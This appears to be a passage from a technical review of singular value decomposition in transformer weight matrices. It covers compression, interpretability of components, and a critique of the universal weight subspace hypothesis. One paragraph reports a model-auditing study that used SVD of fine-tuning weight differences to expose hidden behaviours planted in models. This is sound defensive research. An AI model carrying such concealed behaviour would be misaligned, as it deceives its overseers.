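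The last two scale-related controls are weaker evidence than they seem. The edit that matches activation scale leaves the layer's overall activations about as large as the deletion does, with a similar variance in the attention scores. But it may change the activations less than the deletion does, so it does not show that equal changes in output have unequal effects. The rotation result is hard to explain. If the rotation completely replaced the learned directions, it removed them just as the deletion did, yet Llama lost only 7 points.

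Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell gradually as Shihab and colleagues weakened the top components. It started at 57.8 percent, fell to 53.9 when they multiplied the components' singular values by 0.75, to 46.8 at 0.5 and 38.6 at 0.25, and reached 32.7 when they deleted the components. This pattern makes it unlikely that the damage comes from some failure specific to setting values to zero.

In the same model, deleting the smaller half of the components left accuracy at 57.9 percent. Shihab and colleagues also tried rescaling the remaining components by a factor of 1.03 to restore the matrix's original sum of squared weights. The smaller half therefore accounted for only about 6 percent of that sum in these layers. The same deletion may reduce accuracy more in layers with less concentrated spectra.

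The top components of the other matrices mattered too. Deleting the top 1 percent from the query and key matrices lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 25.1 points. The same cut lowered it by 14.7 points in the value and attention-output matrices and by 17.2 in the feed-forward matrices. All the cuts together lowered it by 32.4 points, well below the 57-point total of the separate drops. Part of the difference may be due to redundancy between the matrices, but a score that has already dropped also has less room to fall.

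The damage depended heavily on the test. The query-key deletion raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10 but cut its GSM8K accuracy by over two-fifths. In a separate sample of 400 examples, the share of answers that attached a number or intermediate result to the wrong person or object rose from 12 to 33 percent after the deletion. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text does not require keeping track of these links, so losing that ability barely changes average perplexity. The rankings that Staats and colleagues found with perplexity might therefore differ on reasoning tasks.

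The top components remained important after post-training. The same kind of deletion lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's GSM8K score from 79.1 to 55.6 percent, while the random control lowered it to 77.8. This is consistent with the BoolQ result for the largest components, but it does not test the claim about small ones.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their order, because the preprint's tables give different figures. For the query-key deletion in Llama, the drop on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, is 26.9 points in one table and 13.8 in another, and the average drop over the five benchmarks is 22.8 or 19.5. Either figure is several times the drop from the random edit, but the results need an independent replication, preferably one that includes ordinary layers.

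### Why compression weights the error by activations

Removing components saves storage only if engineers remove many of them. A rank-r approximation of an m × n matrix needs r(m + n) numbers, while the full matrix needs mn. For a square matrix of side 4,096, these counts are equal at r = 2,048, so dropping the smaller half of the components saves nothing. Saving 20 percent means keeping the largest 1,638 components and dropping the other 60 percent. In a random square matrix, the smallest 60 percent of components hold about 19 percent of the weight variance.

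A more elongated matrix takes less storage after fewer components are removed. A 4,096 by 16,384 matrix breaks even at 3,277 of its 4,096 components, and keeping 2,621 saves 20 percent. The matrices for individual attention heads are even more elongated. Halving the components of a 128 by 4,096 query matrix cuts its storage by 48 percent, so removing the smaller half, which Llama tolerates in some layers, could be useful in practice.

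At cuts this deep, the choice of what to drop matters a lot. A better target than the error in the weights is the error in the layer's output:

average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^(1/2)‖²

where Ŵ is the compressed matrix, the squared norm on the right is the sum of squared entries, and C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The right-hand side has the form that the Eckart-Young theorem covers, with WC^(1/2) in place of W. The method is therefore to run some sample text through the model to estimate C, decompose WC^(1/2), keep its first r components, and multiply the result by the inverse of C^(1/2).

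In the example with singular values 10 and 1, this multiplication turns them into 1 and 10, so the rank-one approximation keeps the second component, which carries 99 percent of the output variance. In general, the best approximation mixes W's components to fit the directions in which the inputs vary most, rather than selecting some of them unchanged.

This also explains how a model can be compressible even when its weight matrices are not close to low-rank. Yu and Wu (2023) found that transformer features, the vectors that pass between layers, are low-rank but the weights are not. If the features x lie mostly in a few directions, so do the outputs Wx, even if W scales all directions equally.

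Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are equal. The spectrum then provides no basis for ranking the components, and keeping a random half of them loses about half the output variance. But if the input variance along the k-th direction is proportional to 1/k, keeping the half with the most input variance loses only 8 percent. If the input variance falls more slowly, as k^(−1/2), the loss is about 30 percent. Liu, Paquette and Sous fitted activation exponents below 1, so choosing components by input variance may help less in real layers than the 1/k example suggests.

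The sample text therefore affects which parts of the model compression keeps. Suppose only one token in a thousand has any input along a certain direction, and the squared input averages 100 for those tokens. That direction's c_k is 0.1, lower than that of a direction where the squared input averages 1 across all tokens. Compression would tend to drop the rare direction first, even if a particular language or type of calculation depended on it. Compressing the early layers also changes the inputs to later ones, so a C estimated from the original model becomes less accurate for deeper layers.

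Weighting by activations accounts for c_k but not h_k, the effect of an output error on the loss. We can estimate h_k from gradients, but this requires a backward pass through the model on the sample text. A low average error in each layer's output does not guarantee that the compressed model works well. The gap that Shihab and colleagues found between perplexity and GSM8K is a reason to test the model on more than ordinary text.

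## Do the largest components correspond to anything a person can interpret?

The best-known evidence that people can interpret many of these directions is a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*. They turned the singular vectors of GPT-2's matrices into lists of words and found that most lists had a clear theme. However, a model can also rely on a component whose direction has no meaning a person could name.

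### Reading a component as a list of words

GPT-2 keeps one vector per token in an embedding matrix E. To predict the next token, it compares its final vector with each of these. The same comparison works for any direction u with the right number of coordinates:

t = Eu

The tokens with the highest scores in t are the ones that u would promote if the model added u to its final vector. Flipping the signs of both singular vectors leaves a component unchanged, so each component gives two equally valid lists, one of the highest-scoring tokens and one of the lowest-scoring.

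Millidge and Black worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks. For attention heads, they decomposed the product of the value and attention-output matrices. In one head of a late block, separate components corresponded to words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a component with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other.

They then labelled the first 40 components of all 24 up projections by hand, 960 in total. A component counted as readable if roughly 70 to 80 percent of the words in its list shared a theme. In the later blocks, about 70 to 80 percent of the top components were readable. In the early blocks most were not, and some of the readable ones concerned punctuation or word endings. The method never worked on query-key products, perhaps because those often match tokens by position or grammar rather than topic.

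When components were ranked by singular value and judged by hand, the few dozen after the first were the most interpretable. The first usually failed the test because it listed very common words, and almost nothing beyond about the hundredth was interpretable. Davis Brown, who decomposed the weights of image classifiers, also found the top direction systematically less interpretable. In the classifier VGG-16, it tended to encode a fur or hair texture, which many classes share.

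Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 label the first 30 components of the up and down projections in three sizes of GPT-2. It rated 70 to 80 percent as readable, with no decline from the first component to the thirtieth. They call the disagreement between these labels and their own a major inconsistency. One of the worked examples in their prompt labels a list of very common words "prepositions", though the human labellers rejected lists of that kind. This example may explain part of the disagreement by leading GPT-3 to accept such lists.

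Any direction, even a random one, gives a list of top words. If GPT-2's roughly 50,000 token vectors were spread evenly, the best word for a random direction would still score more than four standard deviations above the average. Millidge and Black ran random matrices through the same procedure and saw no themes, so the projection alone does not create them. But they don't report how many random lists GPT-3 accepted, and they note that it tended to invent meanings for meaningless lists. Without that false-positive rate, the 70 to 80 percent is hard to judge.

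A readable list does not require sophisticated processing either. Latent semantic analysis, an old information-retrieval method, takes the SVD of a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document, and its components are often readable too.

### Components at work inside attention heads

Later studies looked at which inputs activate a component, an approach that also works for query-key products. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied GPT-2 small on three narrow tasks. One was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for every component, using a loss that penalised large weights and departures from the model's original predictions.

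With 9 percent of the components left, accuracy on this task was 70 percent, compared with 79 percent for the full model. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", accuracy was 75 percent with 3 percent of the components, compared with 77 percent for the full model. Results were worse on the third task, comparing years, where the exact-match score was 0.33. Keeping the learned selection of components preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping the largest components or a random set.

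A component's size indicates little about its role, as one head in block 9 shows. Its largest query-key component only marks a position, responding 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of the text than to any other, whatever that token is. The seventh largest separates people's names from action words, and the twenty-eighth picks out names, often more strongly at their first mention. All three received high learned weights, and Ahmad and colleagues describe them as supporting the task together.

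However, the method can only choose among singular vectors, so selecting only a few of them does not show that they are the model's natural units. Learning weights over a randomly rotated set of directions from the same matrices would test whether they are.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, split a head's preference for one token over the others into one term per component. By the end of training, a few terms dominated in Pythia-160M heads already known to take part in the indirect object task. As a control, they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the pattern disappeared. The sparsity therefore depends on the learned directions and not on a few large singular values. The largest terms often came from the components with the smallest singular values.

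They also report that one to four components are typically enough to reconstruct the preference, but this criterion is lenient. The count is the fewest terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, 5, 5, −4, −4 and −4, the total is 3 and a single term is enough to reach it, although all six are large.

Several other studies treat singular vectors as units of meaning. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) divides GPT-2's feed-forward matrices into pairs of directions, one that detects an input pattern and one that writes the response. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the value-output products of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without data. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies the word-list method to individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. These analyses would be misleading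 if singular vectors were usually mixtures of unrelated things, and there are mathematical reasons to expect such mixtures.

### Features need not be perpendicular

Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a direction that represents something the model uses, such as "this word is a name". Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another by construction, but features need not be.

Suppose a matrix responds equally strongly to two features, a and b, of length one and 60 degrees apart, and sends them to perpendicular outputs. Then

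WᵀW = aaᵀ + bbᵀ

Applying this matrix to a + b gives 1.5(a + b), and applying it to a − b gives 0.5(a − b). The two components therefore point along the sum and the difference, and account for 75 and 25 percent of the variance, respectively. The first lies 30 degrees from both a and b, and the second lies 60 degrees from a and 120 degrees from b, so neither component matches a feature even though the matrix is built only from a and b.

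The sum and the difference could both still be readable. If a stood for dogs and b for cats, the sum might list words about pets, and the difference would have dog words at one end and cat words at the other. We can't tell from the word list whether Millidge and Black's fire-and-ice component is such a difference between two separate features or a single temperature feature.

With more features, the largest component can be further from all of them. If there are 50 equally strong features and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the first component points along their average and accounts for 12 percent of the variance, over six times as much as any other component. Yet it is 70 degrees from every feature. This may be why top components often encode something generic, such as common words or fur.

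Franco and colleagues explain when a singular vector should match a feature. Let the columns of X and Y be the features that can occur in the query token and the key token. Suppose a head should give a score of 1 when x₁ meets y₁ and 0 for every other pair. The least-squares solution for the query-key product is

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ x₁ y₁ᵀ (YYᵀ)⁻¹

This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ and (YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁. Franco and colleagues prove a matching result for a head trained with the usual attention function. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vectors are exactly x₁ and y₁. If the only features are a and b from the example and the head detects a, its singular vector is perpendicular to b and 30 degrees from a. That direction is good for detecting a without interference from b, but it is not the direction that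 represents a.

In their simulations, the features moved as they trained together with the attention weights. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and a head that had to recognise 20 pairs, the 40 features involved became nearly perpendicular and lined up with singular vectors. Pairs with higher target scores got larger singular values, so here the singular values did track importance. When the team froze the features and made them about as uneven as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75, an angle of up to about 41 degrees.

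In real models, many heads and layers also use the same features, and each may need a different set of those features to be perpendicular. Franco and colleagues studied one head at a time and did not examine features directly in real models.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut each matrix into blocks of columns and decompose each block separately, so directions from different blocks need not be perpendicular. In four of the five down projections they tabulate for Gemma-2-2B, block directions carried an average of 11 to 17 percent of the squared length of the layer's actual output, compared with 1 to 2 percent for components of the whole matrix.

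That comparison makes the blocks look better than they are. At the default settings, each method supplies 36 directions. The shares along 36 perpendicular directions can add up to at most 100 percent, but the block shares add up to about 400 percent or more, so many of the block directions must nearly coincide. The whole-matrix components do not overlap, and together they account for roughly half of the output.

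### Components with nearly equal singular values

Even a well-chosen set of perpendicular directions is only meaningful if it is stable. The Davis-Kahan theorem, which Wedin extended from eigenvectors to singular vectors, limits how far a small change E to a matrix can turn one of them:

sin(angle) ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and δ is the distance from the component's new singular value to the nearest old singular value of any other component. When δ is small, the theorem guarantees very little.

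For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal positions of a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1.00 turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees but changes the singular values by less than 1 percent. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same addition would turn the vectors by about half a degree.

In a power-law spectrum with α = 2, the second singular value is 29 percent below the first, but the 51st is only 1 percent below the 50th. The gaps are even smaller deep in the bulk. In a 4,096 × 4,096 random matrix with entries of standard deviation 0.02, neighbouring singular values differ by about 0.0006 on average. Random noise with 3 percent of the weights' standard deviation would typically rotate neighbouring singular vectors by tens of degrees, but add only 0.1 percent to the sum of squared weights.

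When several components have similar singular values, an interpretation of any one of them may no longer hold after another thousand training steps. The space they span is much more stable, provided a clear gap separates their singular values from the rest. The problem is probably smaller for the heads that Millidge and Black examined, since the singular values they plotted are fairly well spaced down to the 64th.

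### More features than dimensions

A matrix that takes 768-dimensional vectors as input has at most 768 components. Models seem to use many more features than that, which is called superposition. It works because only a few features are active at a time, so their directions can overlap somewhat without too much interference.

If a matrix represents many more features than it has dimensions, most features cannot have a component of their own. A feature whose direction is unrelated to the singular vectors of a 768-dimensional matrix is spread over about 256 of them, as measured by the participation ratio. If 100 features of equal length are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the matrix that holds them has 20 equal singular values, so its singular vectors are arbitrary even though the matrix contains only features. In Franco and colleagues' simulations, when a head had to detect more features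 than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still matched a feature, but the least important features shared a singular vector.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also argues that truncated SVD, which keeps only a few components, misses much of the structure in a model's representations because they typically span all the available dimensions. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a dictionary with more directions than dimensions and describe each activation with a few of those directions.

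Overlapping features also create connections the model has no use for. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The effective connection from feature i to feature j is the dot product of their directions. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but 100 directions in 20 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so some features also connect to others. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted connections interference weights. In a second toy model with a more complicated task, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe the results as very preliminary.

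Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They multiplied its matrices together to get every direct connection between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. For the token "IN", the strongest direct connection to an output promotes "utions", as if to complete a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection makes the model's predictions worse whenever it has an effect, though other paths usually outweigh it.

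This matters for word lists because the scores Eu are the same kind of connection, from one direction to every output token. The top word on a component's list may be interference, but not necessarily. In the same model, the largest connections of a feature for Chinese text pointed to sensible continuations and did help.

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful connections at every size. They also ranked connections by how much each changed the model's output probabilities on real text. Removing the lowest-ranked 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Removing connections by size did far more damage. But about half of a random sample of connections helped on average, so filtering alone did not leave a model simple enough for a person to interpret.

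### Checks on a proposed meaning

The word lists need a stricter control than random matrices. An analyst can take the top 50 singular vectors, mix them with a random rotation, and read the mixtures in the same way. If the mixtures are just as readable, the space they span has a theme, but the individual components are no easier to interpret than other directions in that space.

Whoever scores the lists should not know which are real. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a suitable test for sparse autoencoders. A language model is given four texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. For components, the analyst could show four words from a list and one from elsewhere. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, which gives the test a known baseline, and the scorer has no room to invent themes.

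Another check is to train the same model from a different random seed and compare the word lists. The two runs' internal coordinates do not correspond, but the lists are comparable because both runs score the same vocabulary. In Olah and colleagues' first toy model, the real weights agreed between two seeds, while the interference weights were independent. In some other settings, both runs reached the same arrangement of features, in which case even the interference weights can agree. Where singular values are close, the comparison should use groups of components. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders by measuring how well the leading singular directions from one seed account for the features from another.

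The most direct way to test an interpretation of a component is to change the component and see whether the output changes as predicted. Manvi and Tajreen added their block directions to the vectors inside Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting change in every token's score with the change the word list predicts. The table gives the rank correlation between the actual and predicted changes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

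| Layers | Down projection | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the early down projections, the word list reveals almost nothing about a component's effect, because later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output. The high value for the last down projection is almost guaranteed, since only a normalisation and the comparison with the token vectors come after it. The last attention output still passes through that layer's feed-forward sub-layer, which may be why its value is lower. A readable list from an early layer therefore needs supporting evidence from the inputs that activate the component.

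When Millidge and Black deleted the fire component from its head, the probability of "fire" in a fitting sentence fell more than when they deleted other components, but deleting a single component rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Ahmad and colleagues got a much larger effect on pronouns. They set the gender components to values typical of the opposite gender and multiplied their singular values, by 20 in one set of tests, and nearly all predictions flipped. This shows that the components can control the pronoun when amplified, but not how much they contribute at their normal size.

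The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* tests the largest component in models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour. It takes the difference between each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the largest component. This exposed the behaviour in 85 to 98 percent of cases for models trained on synthetic documents, but in only 18 to 38 percent, near the baseline, for models trained on transcripts of another model's conversations.

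## Do models trained on different tasks share the same few components?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks have weights that lie close to one small set of directions in each layer, which they call a universal subspace. If they are right, an engineer could store hundreds of models as one shared set of directions plus a short list of coefficients for each model.

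The project page, *The UNIVERSAL Weight SUBSPACE HYPOTHESIS*, says that models trained on disjoint data collapse into the same subspace, and suggests that architecture shapes the geometry more than data does. The paper's October 2026 revision is more careful in places. It calls the subspaces specific to an architecture, leaves the separate effects of initialisation, data and other factors to future work, and acknowledges that its adapter analysis depends on how adapters happen to be stored. But its abstract still says that networks converge to shared subspaces regardless of initialisation, task or domain.

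### Finding the shared directions

Kaushik and colleagues treat each layer separately. For a collection of models with one architecture, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the same layer from every model and stack the weights in one array. For the transformers, leave out the first and last layers, whose shapes vary with the task.
2. Subtract the mean.
3. Decompose the array and keep the leading directions, either a fixed number (often 16) or enough to reach a chosen share of the variance.
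4. Project a model's weights onto these directions to get its coefficients, then rebuild the layer from them.
5. For a new task, freeze the directions and train only the coefficients.

A stack of matrices has three axes: models, rows and columns. Higher-order SVD, the method in step 3, can decompose the stack along more than one axis and keep the leading directions of each. When applied along a single axis, it is the same as PCA.

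The method is easiest to describe for LoRA adapters, each of which adds a product BA to a frozen matrix. Mistral-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so the A factor of a rank-16 adapter consists of 16 vectors of that length. Stacking the A factors from 500 adapters gives 8,000 vectors. Kaushik and colleagues subtract the average vector from each and run PCA on the results. They do the same for the B factors.

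### How well do the rebuilt models work?

The table compares original models with versions rebuilt from shared directions. Vision Transformers (ViTs) and ResNet-50s classify images, and Stable Diffusion XL generates them. The Stable Diffusion XL score measures how well an image matches its description.

| Models | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| ViTs that helped build the basis | 94.4% | 94.1% |
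| ViTs held out of the basis | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50s, some fine-tuned | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Nine ResNet-50s trained from scratch, target held out | 81.00% | 77.91% |
| Stable Diffusion XL adapters, target held out | 19.73 | 19.83 |

The ViT basis has 16 directions per layer and comes from about 500 models. On held-out ViTs, the error rate rises from 8.7 to 12.2 percent, so the rebuilt models make about 40 percent more mistakes. Each ViT figure averages only four or five models. Among the five ResNets, the drop is larger than average on pet breeds, where accuracy falls from 93.5 to 83.8 percent.

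Training only the coefficients also works fairly well on new tasks. RoBERTa averaged 84.0 on six GLUE tasks with a basis built from the other tasks' adapters, compared with 83.7 for ordinary LoRA. A ViT with 10,000 trainable coefficients reached 90.1 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8 percent when all 86 million weights were trained. The gap was wider on flower species, where the scores were 90.1 and 98.8 percent.

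Both adaptation experiments lack an obvious baseline. The GLUE experiment doesn't compare the shared directions with random ones. Random directions might have done nearly as well, since VeRA, whose test set-up the experiment follows, adapts models through frozen random matrices. The ViT experiment doesn't include a frozen base model with a newly trained classifier. A classifier for 100 categories on a ViT of this width has 76,900 parameters, so the 10,000 coefficients cannot include it. Much of the accuracy may come from the classifier and the base model's features.

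### What remains after subtracting the mean?

A collection of fine-tuned models contains many near-copies of one base model. Write the matrix of model t as

W_t = W₀ + Δ_t

where W₀ is the base model's matrix and Δ_t is the change that fine-tuning made. The spectrum of the stack depends heavily on which mean the procedure subtracts.

Suppose the procedure handles full matrices as it handles adapters, by stacking the rows of all the matrices and subtracting one average row. If the changes average to about zero, PCA then finds the components of

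W₀ᵀW₀ + average of Δ_tᵀΔ_t

apart from the correction for the average row. If each change is 2 percent as large as W₀, the second term holds only 0.04 percent of the variance, so the result is essentially the base matrix's own spectrum. It would look the same if the tasks had nothing in common, and even if nobody had fine-tuned the models at all.

Subtracting the average matrix instead would remove W₀, because every model contains it. The spectrum would then describe how the models differ, which is the evidence needed to support a claim about different tasks.

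The paper says that its analysis of full weights is effectively the same as its analysis of adapters, which suggests that the mean is a single average row. But the reported ViT accuracy of 94.1 percent suggests that the rebuilt models keep the base weights in some form, probably inside a full-size mean. If each ViT matrix kept only 16 of its 768 input directions and no separate copy of the base weights, it would lose most of its variance, and such high accuracy would be very surprising.

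The memory figures suggest the opposite. Kaushik and colleagues report that 150 gigabytes of ViTs and 1.6 terabytes of LLaMA models shrink more than a hundredfold. The LLaMA collection has 50 models of about 32 gigabytes each, so storing even one full-size average would limit its saving to fiftyfold, unless they compress the average too. It is therefore unclear which axis they decomposed for full weight matrices and which mean they subtracted, and this makes the ViT and LLaMA spectra hard to interpret. The scree plots don't resolve the question because they show only the first 100 or so components.

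### Shared directions or a shared starting point?

The best-known objection is that the 500 Vision Transformers are all fine-tunes of one base model. A commenter called modeless raised it in the Hacker News discussion *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), arguing that the subspace is universal only to that base model and that it is no surprise its fine-tunes resemble one another. Another commenter, mlpro, asked why models trained on very different data should be similar. In reply, modeless said that nearly all of their training was identical, with the same data in the same order and the same optimiser, followed by a little fine-tuning.

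The paper's list of ViTs supports this. Its caption describes them as fine-tuned models and names a single checkpoint, although the text says they had varying initialisations. Many also seem to come from the same few projects. At least 16 have names beginning with "square_run", and 23 others share a naming pattern that suggests repeated runs and cross-validation folds of one experiment. The 50 LLaMA-3-8B models are also fine-tuned, as are Kaushik and colleagues' Flan-T5 models, which were fine-tuned on GLUE tasks.

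Overlap in training datasets weakens the held-out test. Kaushik and colleagues excluded the held-out ViTs when building the basis, but they may have included other models trained on the same datasets. At least five models on the list have Food-101, a set of food photographs, in their names, and several have CIFAR-10. A held-out model can therefore be very similar to one used to build the basis. Holding out every model trained on a given dataset would be a fairer test of unseen tasks.

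The rebuilt ViTs also presumably keep their own classifiers, since the decomposition leaves out the last layer. To test how much the shared directions contribute, one could rebuild each model without them, using the base weights in the middle layers and the fine-tuned model's own first and last layers. If these models scored close to 88 percent on the held-out tasks, the 16 directions would be adding almost nothing to their accuracy.

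Models fine-tuned from the same base do not necessarily change in the same directions. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model with six losses on identical data. Three of the losses, all variants of imitating example answers, gave nearly the same weight change, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the weights in an orthogonal subspace and gave the most accurate model. A basis built from imitation-trained models could therefore miss the changes from preference training, even with the same base model and data. It would be a real finding if models fine-tuned on hundreds of unrelated tasks shared a few directions of change, but showing this requires measuring the weight changes themselves.

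### What the adapters add

LoRA adapters avoid part of this problem because an adapter contains only the change to the base weights. For 500 Mistral-7B adapters trained on different language tasks, Kaushik and colleagues report that most of the variance is in 16 or fewer directions in every layer. If the A factors were independent random vectors, 16 directions would hold only about 1 percent of the variance, so chance does not explain the concentration.

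A shared random seed might explain why adapters trained on different tasks appear to share the same few components. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The adapters all have rank 16, so each A factor has 16 rows. If one script started all 500 adapters from the same random A, and training moved A only a little, the 8,000 stacked rows would be 500 near-copies of the same 16. They would span about 16 directions whatever the tasks were. It is easy to check for a shared seed by comparing the A factors directly. The B factors are a cleaner test of whether the tasks share components, because they start at zero.

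The stored factors are also partly arbitrary. As with an attention head's value and attention-output matrices, putting an invertible matrix R and its inverse between B and A leaves their product unchanged, so two adapters can make identical changes to a model and have different factors. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge this in the revision, saying that their analysis describes the factors that standard training produces and that decomposing the products BA would remove the ambiguity. Multiplying R⁻¹ into A mixes its 16 rows but leaves the space they span unchanged, so the ambiguity affects the sizes of the components more than the overall subspace. Decomposing the product would also show whether B uses a given direction in A, which matters because a direction that B ignores has no effect on the model.

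The memory saving is another reason to be cautious about the number 16. Kaushik and colleagues report a 19-fold reduction in memory for the 500 adapters. Storing 16 directions for each factor of the query, key and value adapters, plus the coefficients, would give a reduction of about 140-fold. A 19-fold reduction would correspond to more than 100 directions per factor. Perhaps 16 directions hold most of the variance but good performance requires many more.

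Their main reply to doubts about the subspace is a control in which they rebuilt the adapters from the directions outside it, and performance dropped sharply. This shows that the adapters need the main directions, but not how those directions came to be shared. If the main directions were just the span of a common starting A, removing them would also ruin every adapter. A better control would use the same number of directions from a basis chosen without using the trained adapters, such as the initial A factors or random directions.

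Held-out adapters are stronger evidence. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt Mistral adapters for tasks that were not used to compute the basis, and report robust performance. Their rebuilt Stable Diffusion XL adapters matched the originals when each was rebuilt from a basis computed from the other adapters. Memorising particular tasks cannot explain these results, but a shared seed still could, because a held-out adapter trained with the same script would start from the same A matrix.

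### Why independently trained transformers do not line up

Fine-tuned models keep their hidden units in the same order as the base model, but models trained from different random starts do not. In a feed-forward sub-layer, let U be the up projection, D the down projection and φ the nonlinear function, which acts on each hidden unit separately. For any reordering P of the hidden units,

D φ(Ux) = (DPᵀ) φ(PUx)

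so swapping the rows of U and making the same swap in the columns of D leaves the output unchanged. A ViT of the size in the paper has 3,072 hidden units per feed-forward sub-layer, and training has no reason to prefer one order over another. Its 12 attention heads per block can also change places. So can the 768 coordinates of the main vector, provided that every matrix that reads or writes the vector uses the new order.

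PCA on flattened weights can make models that compute exactly the same function appear to share nothing. Suppose we make 100 copies of one transformer, randomly shuffle the hidden units within each layer of each copy, and flatten each copy's up projections into one long vector. On average, any two copies will have only about one of a layer's 3,072 hidden units in the same place. If the units' weight vectors are roughly perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine similarity between two copies is only about 1/3,072. PCA then finds 99 components, each with about 1 percent of the variance.

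Stacking rows, as in the adapter analysis, makes the order of the outputs irrelevant, because PCA does not depend on the order of its data points. The order of the inputs still matters. If C is the covariance of one model's rows, reordering the model's inputs by a permutation matrix P changes the covariance to PCPᵀ. Averaged over many random reorderings, this approaches a matrix with one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere else. The eigenvalues of that matrix are all equal, except possibly the one for the all-ones direction.

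A flat pooled spectrum from independently trained transformers would therefore not refute the hypothesis, since the models might share a structure in different coordinates. A concentrated spectrum from fine-tunes does not support the hypothesis for independent models either, because fine-tunes inherit their coordinates from the base. A fair comparison has to align the models first, for example by matching hidden units that respond to the same inputs. Other researchers build the symmetry into their tools. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes networks that take another network's weights as input. Some represent those weights as a graph, so the order of the units has no effect, but these designs are slow and need a lot of memory. More efficient designs need careful adjustment for each new architecture.

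### Do the models trained from scratch settle it?

Kaushik and colleagues answer the objection about shared base models with three collections of models trained wholly or mostly from scratch. The most important collection is nine ResNet-50s, each trained from its own random weights. Their training images were very different, including ordinary photographs, medical scans, faces and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of these models twice, once from a basis that included the model being rebuilt and once from a basis built only from the other eight.

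| Share of variance kept | Accuracy, target in the basis | Accuracy, target held out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 71.56% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 78.26% | 77.91% |
| 90% | 80.45% | 80.41% |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% |

The original models average 81.00 percent. The headline figure of 77.91 percent corresponds to 80 percent of the variance, and holding out the target makes almost no difference at that level. Because the networks share no base model, the result shows that independently trained networks have something in common.

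The shared components, however, are much smaller than a set of directions for a whole layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image, with one kernel for each pair of input and output channels. Kaushik and colleagues split every layer into its kernels, write each kernel as a row of numbers and stack the rows from all the models. Most ResNet-50 kernels that cover more than one pixel are 3 × 3, which gives rows of nine numbers. The PCA finds shared patterns among these nine numbers, and the basis contains no information about which channels connect to which.

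A standard ResNet-50 has 52 convolutional layers after its first, the same number as in the experiment, and 36 of them have 1 × 1 kernels. Each of these kernels is a single number, so one direction reproduces it perfectly. These 36 layers hold about half the network's convolutional weights, which stay the same whether or not the projection is applied to them.

The reported coefficient counts fit this reading. The 3 × 3 layers contain about 1.26 million kernels. In a related experiment that trained the coefficients, Kaushik and colleagues list 1.28 million coefficients at 60 percent of the variance (about 1.0 per kernel) and 2.10 million at 80 percent (about 1.7 per kernel). Separate coefficients for the 1 × 1 layers would add another 12 million.

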